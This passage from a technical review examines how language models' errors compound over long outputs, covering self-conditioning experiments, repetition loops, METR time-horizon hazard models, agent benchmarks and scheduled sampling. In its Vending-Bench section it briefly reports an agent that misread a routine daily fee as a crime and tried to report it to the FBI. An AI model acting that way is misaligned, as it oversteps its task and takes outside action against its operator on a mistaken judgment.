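Suppose "adult" is worth 84, "fault" −19 and "could" 25, so the correct running totals are 84, 65 and 90. A model that writes 84, 66 and 91 has made only one mistake, because 91 is the correct sum of 66 and 25. *Step accuracy* checks each total against the one before it, so it counts the third step as correct. *Task accuracy* requires every total so far to be right, so it counts the run as a failure from the second step onwards.

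Task accuracy would fall with length even if step accuracy stayed constant, but Sinha and colleagues found that step accuracy fell too. They tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters, and all except the smallest got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 steps in more than half of its runs. The models stayed almost perfect over long runs when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add pairs of numbers. They seem to struggle with keeping a running total while looking things up.

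### Separating length from earlier errors

Step accuracy could fall because the history gets longer or because it contains more mistakes. To separate these two causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format and chose what share of them would be wrong. They then measured accuracy at turn 100 for each share of errors, so the length of the history stayed the same.

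With an error-free history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start. Accuracy at turn 100 rose with model size and was nearly perfect for models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3. Adding errors to the history lowered accuracy at turn 100, and a larger share of wrong answers lowered it further. This happened in the largest models too, so increasing model size removed the decline due to length but not the self-conditioning.

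Sinha and colleagues suggest that errors in the history still affected larger models because these models are better at continuing a text in the most likely way. The same ability lets a model learn a task from examples in its prompt, and a history full of wrong totals gives it examples of doing the task wrong. This agrees with the account in which a predictor estimates the author's skill from earlier mistakes. Larger models also start with nearly perfect scores on a clean history, so they have more accuracy to lose, and a bigger drop doesn't by itself show that they are more sensitive to errors.

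### Thinking, rechecking and shorter histories

The Qwen3 models have a thinking mode, in which they write out their reasoning before each answer. Developers trained this mode with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. With thinking on, accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same however many earlier answers were wrong, even when all of them were.

Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to produce a correct answer instead of the most likely continuation. Or earlier turns may have influenced the models less because the software deletes each turn's reasoning before the next begins. The reasoning they read did not refer back to earlier answers. In this task, a model can ignore its earlier totals and add up the numbers again from the start because all the words are still in the prompt. It could not do this if an earlier answer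 were the only record of something it needed.

Gemma 3 models that reasoned step by step still lost accuracy when their history contained errors. However, their histories also included flawed working, which the researchers had generated with a program, whereas the Qwen3 histories contained only answers. It is therefore unclear from this comparison whether reinforcement learning or the removal of earlier reasoning protected the Qwen3 models. Deleting the earlier working from the Gemma histories didn't resolve this, because the models then stopped writing out their working.

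Sinha and colleagues also told models to check their previous total on every turn and recalculate the whole sum if necessary. This helped Gemma 3 models at first, but the checks used up the context, and accuracy then collapsed sooner than it did without them. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly benefited, and they sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

Shortening the history worked better. The researchers showed Gemma 3 12B only its most recent turns, and the fewer they showed, the longer it kept going. The method suits this task because the next total depends only on the current total and the next word. It doesn't correct a total that is already wrong, and an agent that needed an instruction from 50 turns ago would lose that instruction along with its old mistakes.

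### Newer models given wrong drafts

Thinking offers less protection when the wrong answer is a worked solution to the same problem the model is solving. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) put one or two failed solutions from strong open models into the prompts of 11 reasoning models, and told the models to verify each one before writing a new solution. The table shows accuracy on 21 problems from HMMT, a mathematics competition, with 16 attempts at each problem.

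| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| GPT-5 | 91% | 85% | 86% |
| Nemotron-32B | 80% | 65% | 65% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 59% | 21% | 25% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50% | 37% | 41% |

The strongest models lost little, though Gemini 3 Pro was so close to a perfect score that these problems may have been too easy to reveal an effect. Qwen3-32B lost 13 points on the competition problems, even though thinking models from the same family were unaffected by wrong totals. On a larger set of number puzzles, its accuracy fell from 78% to 43% with one wrong draft. A likely reason is that the model is instructed to study the draft, so it can't ignore it.

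In these puzzles, called Game of 24, the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Each solution can be drawn as a tree of operations, so Cheng and colleagues could count how many changes would turn one solution into another. Solutions that models wrote after seeing a wrong draft were closer to that draft than solutions they wrote without seeing it.

Telling the models that the draft was wrong did not restore their accuracy on most tasks. Cheng and colleagues also separately examined the attempts in which the model had itself judged the draft incorrect. In these cases the Nemotron models partly or fully recovered, but GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse than with no draft, which suggests that a model can recognize a mistake and still be influenced by it.

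Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, found that models became less accurate when a wrong answer appeared as their own earlier reply to the same question. On 43 spatial reasoning problems, the accuracy of three commercial models, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, fell by an average of 37%. Smaller open models lost 10% to 42% of their accuracy after one wrong reply and 24% to 62% after five.

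Much of this was copying. Nam and colleagues used a multiple-choice science test with three wrong options per question, and repeated one randomly chosen wrong option ten times in the history. In every open model they tested, that option made up at least 75% of the wrong answers that followed, compared with a third by chance. Copying can't explain the running-sum result in the same way, because each turn in that task needs a new total.

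Nam and colleagues also tested whether it matters who appears to have made the mistake. On the spatial problems, wrong answers reduced performance about as much when the user suggested them (a fall of 39%) as when they appeared in the model's own replies. On controversial claims, where neither side is an error, models switched sides in 28% of responses when the opposite view appeared as their own and in 18% when it came from the user. The spatial result is evidence against a simple version of the author account, in which only the apparent writer's mistakes should matter.

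An earlier answer can also affect how a model answers a different question. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) puts a Yes or No in the model's previous turn and measures how this changes the odds of each answer to the next question. A fixed step along one internal direction pushed the second answer the opposite way for at most 21% of questions in three base models, but for 96% in Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, so a result from one model may not hold even for closely related models.

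A single error in the middle of a solution often does no harm. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) took correct chains of reasoning, changed one step, cut off the text after it and let the model continue. The model ignored the error and still reached the right answer in 45% of cases, corrected it openly in 27% and carried it through to a wrong answer in 28%. An automatic rule had put 43% of cases in that last group before a model judge reclassified them, so estimates of recovery depend heavily on how the cases are graded.

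### A wrong value is not always a higher error rate

A planted error can persist without making the model worse at the task. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) followed up the running-sum experiment with a 400-step ledger task that scores several skills separately. At each step, Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, had to number the record, copy its code and add two numbers from it. If the code had appeared earlier, the model had to report a duplicate instead.

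In 20 runs with no planted errors, the model never got the record number wrong in 8,000 steps. Its error rate in processing the current record stayed between 0.37% and 0.49%, but its rate of first errors in recognising duplicates rose from 0.19% per step before step 200 to 1.1% after it. In some of the late errors, the model missed a duplicate of a code from 150 or 300 steps earlier, and in others it reported a new code as a duplicate.

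Earlier mistakes can't account for all of this rise. When Serval counted only steps with an error-free history, the rate of duplicate errors still rose, from 3 in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385. Five late errors are too few for a precise estimate, but they suggest that the model would have got worse at this skill even with no earlier errors.

Serval then added 10 to one record number in the model's history. After 16 to 20 more steps, the model's record numbers were still exactly 10 too high in all 20 runs. It had kept adding one correctly, but from the wrong starting value. When a reminder of the true count came before every later record, the model returned to the right number within two steps in all 20 runs.

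The counter was also easy to disturb. When Serval put a block of irrelevant text before every record, the counter went wrong in all 20 full-length runs. The effect on the other calculations was much smaller. In shorter runs of 200 steps, the counter went wrong in 15 out of 20 with the irrelevant text alone and in none when an exact reminder followed that text. Neutral text of the same length as the reminder did not help. A single reminder after the first mistake was unreliable. Of the 15 runs that received one, 5 never returned to the right count and only 4 clearly stayed right to the end.

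These results support having ordinary software store important values and restate them at each step, as an alternative to deleting the history. This works only if the software has the right value. Serval calculated the count outside the model, which is easy for a record number but not for an agent's belief about why a program crashes.

### Earlier measurements on prose

The first attempts to measure exposure bias found much weaker effects. In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, an early version of the work with shuffled prefixes, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) gave a small transformer the beginnings of Wikipedia articles. They compared the 20 words it wrote after a human-written prefix with the 20 it wrote after a prefix of its own. The human prefix raised automatic quality scores by about 1% at most, and raised human ratings by about 1% for quality and 3% for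 consistency with the preceding text. The gap did not grow as prefixes lengthened from 20 to 60 words.

Corrupting the prefix did more harm. Replacing 30% of its words with random ones lowered the quality scores by about 10%, and shuffling it lowered them by 6% to 10%. If the model first wrote some more text after a shuffled prefix, the quality of the text after that dropped less. He et al. concluded that the model could recover from its own errors, which stayed within a range it handled well.

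Arora et al. later found much more accumulated error in GPT-2, partly because they used KL divergence, which a few very unlikely words can dominate. He et al. used scores based on matching phrases and, in a separate test, bounded distances between word distributions. In that test, the model's next-word prediction error was only 1% to 3% larger after its own prefix than after a reference prefix.

Even then, researchers found more damage in tasks with a stricter standard than open-ended prose. Wang and Sennrich (2020) linked exposure bias to hallucination in machine translation, where the output is fluent but does not match the source. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) described how a model that has given a wrong answer can then produce further false claims that justify it. Sinha and colleagues see self-conditioning as consistent with this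 snowballing. The experiment with planted totals adds a control for length and shows that earlier errors affect new calculations even when these no longer depend on the earlier answer being right.

### Repetition loops

Repetition is the clearest example of how a model's own output can trap it. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) planted this error by putting a sentence into a model's context several times, then measured the probability that the model would write it again. The probability rose with each repetition, and it rose faster for sentences to which the model already gave a high probability, such as ordinary sentences from Wikipedia and books, than for less natural ones.

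Loops became rarer as models and training data improved, but they returned in models trained to reason at length. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) built a set of 700 problems to provoke loops, including computing square roots to many digits and solving the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. They distinguished loops of digits from loops of whole statements.

| Model | Digit loops | Statement loops |
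|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17% | 45% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (not a reasoning model) | 25% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking | 5% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking | 4% | 0.3% |

These rates are far higher than those for ordinary hard problems. On a 2025 mathematics competition, no model in the study looped on more than 10% of problems.

Before a statement loop, the model usually restated the same ideas in different words, and later began repeating itself exactly. Words such as "But" and "Wait" became unusually frequent just before the exact repetition began. Models also use these words when they correct an error, so their presence is poor evidence that a model is recovering. Once a loop had started, the model predicted each next token with near certainty, and more and more of its attention went to the repeated text.

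Self-conditioning helps keep loops going but doesn't explain how all of them start. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, found that a small student model looped in 30% of its answers to competition problems when it always took its most probable token, while its teacher looped in 4%. In one case, they gave the teacher the student's text from just before the final loop, and the teacher made progress. The text did not force a loop, so the student's own weaknesses must have contributed to its loop.

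Pipis and colleagues reproduced one such weakness by training small transformers on walks through star-shaped graphs like those of Bachmann and Nagarajan. In the training data, the walk moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and returned to the start with probability 0.3. The centre had five branches, and the model again could not learn which one was right, so it tended to divide the 0.7 among them, giving each about 0.14. This made returning to the start the most probable single move. A model that always took its most probable move therefore often went back and forth, and such a loop can begin without any earlier mistake.

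In another version of the task, the training walks took all five branches equally often. The model still kept a slight preference for the same branches. Its first choice was the same on 80% of consecutive visits to the centre, and its second choice on 60%. The model never acted on its second choice, so copying its own earlier move can't alone explain why that choice persisted.

The researchers could also make loops reinforce themselves by replacing one training example in 1,000 with a walk that only looped. When the model began to loop, its probability of returning to the start again climbed towards 1, whereas without those examples it stayed roughly constant. A long loop in the prefix is strong evidence that the text is one of the rare looping examples, even though the probability of such an example is negligible at the beginning of the text.

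Sampling more randomly breaks many loops, but it doesn't teach the model the right move. In the harder graph task, a model trained on walks with some added exploration and sampled at temperature 1 took about 2.7 times as many steps as a perfect learner would. In the easier version, training on walks that favoured unvisited branches eliminated loops, even when the model always took its most probable move.

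### Planted errors and a model's own errors

Planted errors can show that a mistake in the history causes later mistakes, because the researchers change only the history. They don't show how much of the decline in an ordinary run comes from earlier mistakes, since that depends on how many the model makes on its own. An experiment in which half of the earlier answers are wrong may reveal a strong effect that hardly matters for a model that errs once in 1,000 steps.

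The kind of mistake matters too. A random wrong number may be easier to reject than a plausible one, or it may be more disruptive because the model would never have written it. A model's own mistakes also tend to occur where it is weak. If it has misunderstood a problem, it may fail again even after someone removes its first answer. Nam and colleagues trained models on planted wrong answers. The models became much better at ignoring such answers, but not reliably better at correcting their own failed attempts. The researchers attribute this to two obstacles, the influence of the earlier answer and the models' inability to solve the problem in the first place.

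Researchers can avoid part of this difficulty by comparing a model's own history with a corrected one, as Noorain and colleagues did for chains of tool calls. The difference reflects mistakes the model actually makes.

Outside controlled tasks, the evidence is mostly observational. Sinha and colleagues searched annotated agent failures on three benchmarks for runs in which the agent kept repeating earlier mistakes. They judged that about 48% of the failures in ALFWorld (household tasks in a text environment), 33% in WebShop (online shopping) and 20% in GAIA (questions for a general assistant) resembled self-conditioning. An agent that keeps repeating a failed search may be following the pattern in its history, or it may not know what else to try. Restarting the agent from the same point, with the failed searches replaced by a short note of what they had ruled out, would help distinguish these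 explanations.

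## How success falls with task length in agents

Evaluators rarely have a step-by-step record of an agent's errors, but they usually know whether each run succeeded. Many arguments about compounding error therefore rely on how success rates fall as tasks get longer. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has made the best-known prediction. According to PPC Land, a trade news site, LeCun's slides for a lecture in September 2025 gave the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct as

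P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

Here e is the error rate per token. LeCun called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three assumptions behind the formula: e is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model never corrects an error. Under these assumptions, the success rate halves every ln 2 / −ln(1 − e) steps, which is about 69 steps if e is 1% and 693 if e is 0.1%.

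The assumption that the error rate e is constant matters least. If e alternates between 0 and 2% from step to step, about 36% of 100-step answers have no errors, compared with 37% if e is always 1%. The assumption that errors are independent matters more. Suppose the model has an error rate of 2% per step on the harder half of problems and never errs on the rest. The average rate is still 1%, but 57% of 100-step answers have no errors, and the share never falls below 50% however long the answers get.

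### Adding recovery

To relax the third assumption, Miranda proposes a chain with two states, on track and off track. At each step, a run that is on track goes off with probability e, and a run that is off track returns with probability r. If the run starts on track, the chance that it is off track after t steps is

b_t = e/(e + r) × (1 − (1 − e − r)^t)

With e = 0.01 and r = 0.2, a slip lasts five steps on average, and about 5% of steps are bad in the long run. If r is 0 instead, the chain reduces to LeCun's formula, and 63% of runs have gone wrong by step 100.

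| Recovery chance per step | Off track at step 10 | Off track at step 100 | Off track at step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 9.1% | 43% | 50% |
| 0.05 | 7.7% | 17% | 17% |
| 0.2 | 4.3% | 4.8% | 4.8% |

Even a small chance of recovery stops the decline, but it doesn't make slips less common. In every row, 63% of runs have gone off track at least once by step 100. Recovery helps only if the result depends on the run's final state. A programmer who fixes a bug before delivery has lost little, but an agent that pays the wrong person may be unable to get the money back.

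Real tasks probably include both kinds of mistake. If one slip in 20 is beyond repair, runs fail permanently at a rate of about 0.0005 per step. Success then falls exponentially again, but with a half-life of roughly 1,400 steps instead of 69. LeCun's formula can describe an agent that often recovers if e is the rate of errors the agent never repairs, which may be far lower than its overall error rate.

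The chain simplifies by assuming that a run that has recovered is as reliable as one that never made an error, so it leaves out self-conditioning. Miranda's post proposes testing whether the chain or LeCun's formula better fits the success rates of models that work with a verifier, but it reports no results.

### How METR measures task length

The most widely used data on success and length come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced its method, which has four steps:

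1. Skilled professionals attempt each task, and the geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's length. METR uses estimates where it lacks reliable times.
2. An agent attempts each task several times (six in the current version), and software scores the results.
3. METR fits a logistic curve to the agent's success rate against the logarithm of task length.
4. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's *50% time horizon*.

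Kwa and colleagues put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that by March 2026 the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In November, METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which added much longer and more open-ended tasks.

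The lengths of long tasks are uncertain. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the suite it used before November. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

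METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that length measures a task's difficulty and that agents typically work several times faster than people, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent works for 12 hours. METR's curve also compares different tasks and doesn't record when an agent goes wrong during a long one, which limits what it can show about errors within a run.

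### Constant and falling hazard

The *hazard rate* is the chance of failing at the next moment, given no failure so far. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that a constant hazard rate fitted the results of Kwa and colleagues about as well as their own curve, with one parameter instead of two. If the hazard rate is constant, an agent has a half-life, as in LeCun's formula, but measured in minutes of human work. For example, an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task would have a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

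Under this model, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is 0.32 times its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the measured 80% and 50% horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough, given the noise in the data. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the whole task, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

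People's success rates fell more slowly with task length. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard rate predicts about 6% success at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting failed subtasks, but also that the data might mix people of different abilities.

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis because of a new analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton fitted a *Weibull distribution*, which adds a shape parameter k. If T is the 50% horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is

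S(t) = 0.5^((t/T)^k)

The hazard rate is constant if k is 1 and falls with length if k is below 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model, clustering around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. With k = 0.6, doubling the length lowers the hazard rate by about 24%. The table shows what these values imply for agents and people with the same 50% horizon.

| Task length | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Agents (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
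|---|---|---|---|
| One eighth of the horizon | 92% | 82% | 73% |
| The horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice the horizon | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Eight times the horizon | 0.4% | 9% | 22% |

With a lower k, an agent does better on long tasks and worse on short ones. An agent with a 12-hour horizon succeeds 99% of the time on tasks of about 10 minutes if the hazard is constant, but only on tasks of 37 seconds if k is 0.6. METR's logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. Ord concludes that nobody knows what length of task agents can complete with 99% reliability.

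It is also unclear whether newer agents have become more like people in this respect. A contributor to *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues that the slope of the agents' success curve roughly matched the human slope by Claude Opus 4.5. But Hamilton's estimate of k for that model was close to those for other agents. This puzzled Ord, because a lower k would have explained the unusually large gap between the model's 50% and 80% horizons.

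### Why falling hazard does not prove recovery

As Ord pointed out in 2025, the overall hazard rate can fall even when every task has a constant hazard rate and no mistake is ever repaired. A falling rate alone is therefore not enough to conclude that agents settle into long tasks or repair their mistakes.

Suppose half of all tasks are easy for an agent, with a half-life of 8 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 1 hour. Both kinds come in every length. The agent's overall success rate on tasks of length t hours is then

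S(t) = 0.5 × 0.5^(t/8) + 0.5 × 0.5^t

| Task length | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% | 50% | 71% |
| 2 hours | 84% | 25% | 55% |
| 4 hours | 71% | 6% | 38% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 0.4% | 25% |

Increasing task length from zero to one hour eliminates 29% of successes, while increasing it from eight hours to nine eliminates only 9% of the remaining successes, because almost all of them are on easy tasks. An analyst who saw only the last column would find a falling hazard rate. A Weibull curve through the values for 1 hour and 8 hours has k = 0.67, close to Hamilton's figure for agents. If the easy tasks have a half-life of 16 hours instead, k is 0.57.

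METR's results contain this kind of mixture. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded in all six runs on about a third of tasks, failed in all six on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had been an independent coin toss, only about 3% of tasks would have had the same result in all six. Whether GPT-5 completed a task of this length therefore depended mostly on which task it was.

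Success also varies with the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents at OpenAI succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs finished models.

Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They gave each task its own difficulty and estimated how average difficulty changes with human time. Average difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so agents' success rates fall little over this range, although the tasks get 15 times longer. A fitted hazard curve would make this look like increasing resilience, but the longer tasks in this range are just not much harder for AI.

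Mixtures could also explain part of the difference between agents and people. The human data combine people of different skill levels, and the most skilled account for a larger share of the successes on long tasks. So the lower human value of k is weak evidence that people recover from mistakes more often.

A constant hazard rate would not show that agents never recover, either. In the two-state chain with a few irreparable slips, the hazard is nearly constant after the first steps, even though the agent repairs 19 slips out of 20. To measure recovery, researchers need to record errors within runs and check whether the agent repairs them. Repeating the same task would at least keep differences between tasks from distorting the comparison.

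### Agents that build on their own work

Some benchmarks measure an agent repeatedly as it works. In *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), an agent writes a program and then extends it to meet new requirements at each of several checkpoints. The benchmark has 36 problems with 196 checkpoints in total. The agent starts a fresh session at each checkpoint, so its only history is the code and other files it left behind. It never sees the tests that score its work.

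The pass rate on core tests fell from 64.6% at the first checkpoint to 35.5% at the last. Core tests cover the behaviour described in the current specification, while separate tests check whether earlier features still work. An old bug therefore lowers the core score only if it interferes with a new feature. No agent solved a whole problem, and the best, GPT 5.5, passed every test at only 14.8% of checkpoints.

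The code also became harder to extend. Orlanski and colleagues measured *erosion*, the share of a program's complexity that lies in functions with many branches. It rose in 77% of the agents' runs, compared with 53% of 473 human projects. On one problem, Claude Opus 4.7 kept adding to the main function, growing it from 38 lines to 240. Telling agents to avoid such code made their initial code cleaner but did little to slow the later decline. On average, these agents also passed all the tests at slightly fewer checkpoints.

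A long conversation can't explain this decline, because each session starts fresh. Deleting the history helped models with running sums, but a coding agent's bad decisions remain in its program. Later checkpoints may also be harder in themselves. Orlanski and colleagues never replace the agent's code with a clean reference program, because this would break the link between early decisions and later problems. Running the same checkpoint from the agent's program and from a clean one would show how much of the decline the agent's earlier work caused. They also cite EvoClaw, a benchmark that carries an agent's code through 98 milestones, where pass rates fell from 80% to 38%.

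Conversation can cause a similar loss much sooner. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal them one turn at a time. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, average performance was 39% lower than with the full instruction. Putting the same pieces into a single message removed most of the loss, so the rewording was not the main cause. Models often guessed at missing details, answered too early and kept relying on that answer after the user supplied the real details.

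This supports the idea that early errors persist, but not that they keep multiplying. Performance dropped with only two turns, mainly because the models became less reliable. Their best attempts got only somewhat worse, while the gap between their best and worst attempts more than doubled.

Backlund and Petersson (2025) tested much longer runs in *Vending-Bench*, where an agent manages a simulated vending machine by ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. A run can use more than 20 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that collapsed. Typically, an agent misread a delivery schedule or lost track of an order, then started doing irrelevant things and rarely recovered. In one run, an agent treated the daily fee as a crime and tried to report it to the FBI. The collapses didn't coincide with the model's context filling up, so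 running out of memory is not a good explanation.

Later models earned much more. In Vending-Bench 2, a new version that simulates a year of business starting with $500, Claude Opus 4.5 finished with about $5,000 on average and Claude Opus 4.6 with about $8,000. Agents can therefore run a simple business for a long time without the collapse that LeCun's formula might suggest. The final balance does not show whether a model made fewer mistakes or recovered from more of them. It also includes partial success, whereas a single uncorrected error counts as total failure in LeCun's formula.

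### What an external checker changes

A mathematical proof, by contrast, fails if even one step is invalid. Yet by October 2026, AI systems had produced long proofs that software had checked step by step. An early example is AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind described in *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). It solved three of the six problems in that year's Olympiad, a contest for school students, and wrote its proofs in Lean, a programming language whose software accepts a proof only if every step is valid.

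These proofs show that autoregressive models can produce long arguments without a single invalid step. The models may still make frequent mistakes, because a finished proof contains only the steps that were kept. Successful proofs also leave out the problems a model couldn't solve. For example, AlphaProof solved neither of the contest's two combinatorics problems.

Suppose a proof needs 1,000 steps and the model has a 1% chance of getting each one wrong. It then writes a flawless proof about once in 23,000 attempts. A checker that sees only complete proofs can identify the flawless one, but the model may have to write some 23 million steps first. If the checker instead tests each step as soon as the model writes it, the model can replace bad steps as it goes and needs only about 1,010 steps on average. The software can also delete rejected steps from the prefix so they don't influence what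 the model writes next.

This calculation assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. If an error comes from a misunderstanding, the model may propose the same wrong step every time, and the checker will reject it each time. A valid step can also lead to a dead end, so the model still has to detect when an approach is failing and go back. Lean also doesn't check whether a formal statement captures the question a mathematician meant to ask.

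Outside mathematics, checkers are usually incomplete. A program that gives wrong answers can fail its tests, but one that will be hard to extend may pass. Other work has no automatic test. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, although METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on these tasks.

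The gap between benchmarks and everyday work also appears to be large. Naam (2026) reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the 80%-success horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam inferred the benchmark horizons from a general index of model ability instead of measuring them. Checking during the task cannot account for the whole gap, because reinforcement learning also works best where software can score the results, so models get more effective training for such tasks.

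## Scheduled sampling: mixing the model's own tokens into its training input

Scheduled sampling puts some of the model's own tokens into its training prefixes. This is meant to prepare the model for mistakes that stay in the prefix, whereas an external checker can remove mistakes while the model writes. Bengio and colleagues designed the method for recurrent networks, an older architecture that reads a sequence one token at a time.

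### The algorithm

Training goes through each reference sequence from left to right:

1. The model reads the prefix so far and predicts the next token.
2. The log loss compares the prediction with the reference token for that position.
3. A coin flip decides which token joins the prefix. With probability p it is the reference token, and otherwise it is one the model picks.
4. The same steps repeat at the next position.

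With p = 1 this is teacher forcing, and with p = 0 the model trains entirely on prefixes it wrote itself. An untrained model picks almost random tokens, so p starts high and falls during training. Bengio and colleagues proposed three schedules for p after i batches of data, where k and c set the speed:

- linear: p = max(p_min, k − c × i)
- exponential: p = k^i, with k below 1
- inverse sigmoid: p = k / (k + e^(i/k))

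With k = 1,000, the inverse sigmoid starts at 99.9%, reaches 50% after about 6,900 batches and falls to 4% after 10,000.

The coin flip has to happen at every token. When Bengio and colleagues flipped it once per sequence, so that the model trained on a prefix made up entirely of either correct tokens or its own, the results were as poor as with p = 0.

### Captions, parse trees and speech

Bengio and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. In the first, the model captioned photographs, and they used BLEU, a score from 0 to 100, to measure how much its wording overlapped with human captions. In the second, it wrote the grammatical structure of a sentence as a series of symbols. In the third, it labelled short slices of recorded speech with the sound being spoken.

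| Training prefixes | Captions (BLEU, higher is better) | Parsing (F1, higher is better) | Speech (share of slices wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference tokens only | 28.8 | 86.5 | 46.0% |
| Scheduled sampling | 30.6 | 88.1 | 34.5% |
| Own tokens only | 11.2 | often not valid trees | 35.8% |

The captioning system also won a public competition in 2015. Replacing reference words with words drawn at random from the whole vocabulary raised BLEU to 29.2, so part of the system's gain had nothing to do with the model's own mistakes. Perhaps any noise in the input discourages a model from relying too much on the prefix. Bengio and colleagues could not tell whether scheduled sampling had reduced exposure bias or just overfitting in the parser, which had only 40,000 training examples.

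In the speech task, neighbouring slices of a recording usually have the same label, so a model that always sees the correct previous label can do well by repeating it. The model trained on reference labels got 15% of slices wrong when it was given the correct previous label, but 46% when it had to use its own. When a model was trained on its own labels instead, the previous label was less reliable, so it learned to use the sound. That is also why training with p = 0 worked here and failed on the other two tasks. According to Bengio and colleagues, the resulting model effectively ignored its own predictions, which does little harm when the label can be worked out from the recording.

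### Why the objective has the wrong optimum

Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, showed that scheduled sampling can teach a model to ignore its prefix even when the next token depends on it. Suppose the training data contain only two sequences, "aa" and "bb", in equal numbers. A perfect model picks the first letter at random and then repeats it.

A model trained with p = 0 learns to start with "a" or "b" equally often, which is correct. For the second letter, training puts the model's own first letter in the prefix but takes the label from the reference sequence, which is independent of the model's choice. When the model has picked "a", the reference sequence is "aa" half the time and "bb" half the time, so the label is equally likely to be "a" or "b". The prediction with the lowest log loss is therefore 50% for each letter, whatever the first one was. The trained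 model writes "aa", "ab", "ba" and "bb" equally often, so half of the sequences it writes never occur in the data.

For other values of p, the best prediction is a mixture. Once the model's first tokens are as frequent as those in the data, training pushes its second prediction towards

p × P(second token | first token) + (1 − p) × P(second token)

The last term is the overall frequency of the second token, with the first one ignored.

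| p | Chance of "a" after "a" | Share of impossible sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 25% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |

More data or a larger model would not help, because these are the best values under the training objective. Statisticians call such a method *inconsistent*. Huszár argued that for longer sequences, the ideal model under p = 0 would do little more than count positions and predict the tokens common at each one. He suggested that the captioning system did well because training stopped before the model reached that ideal.

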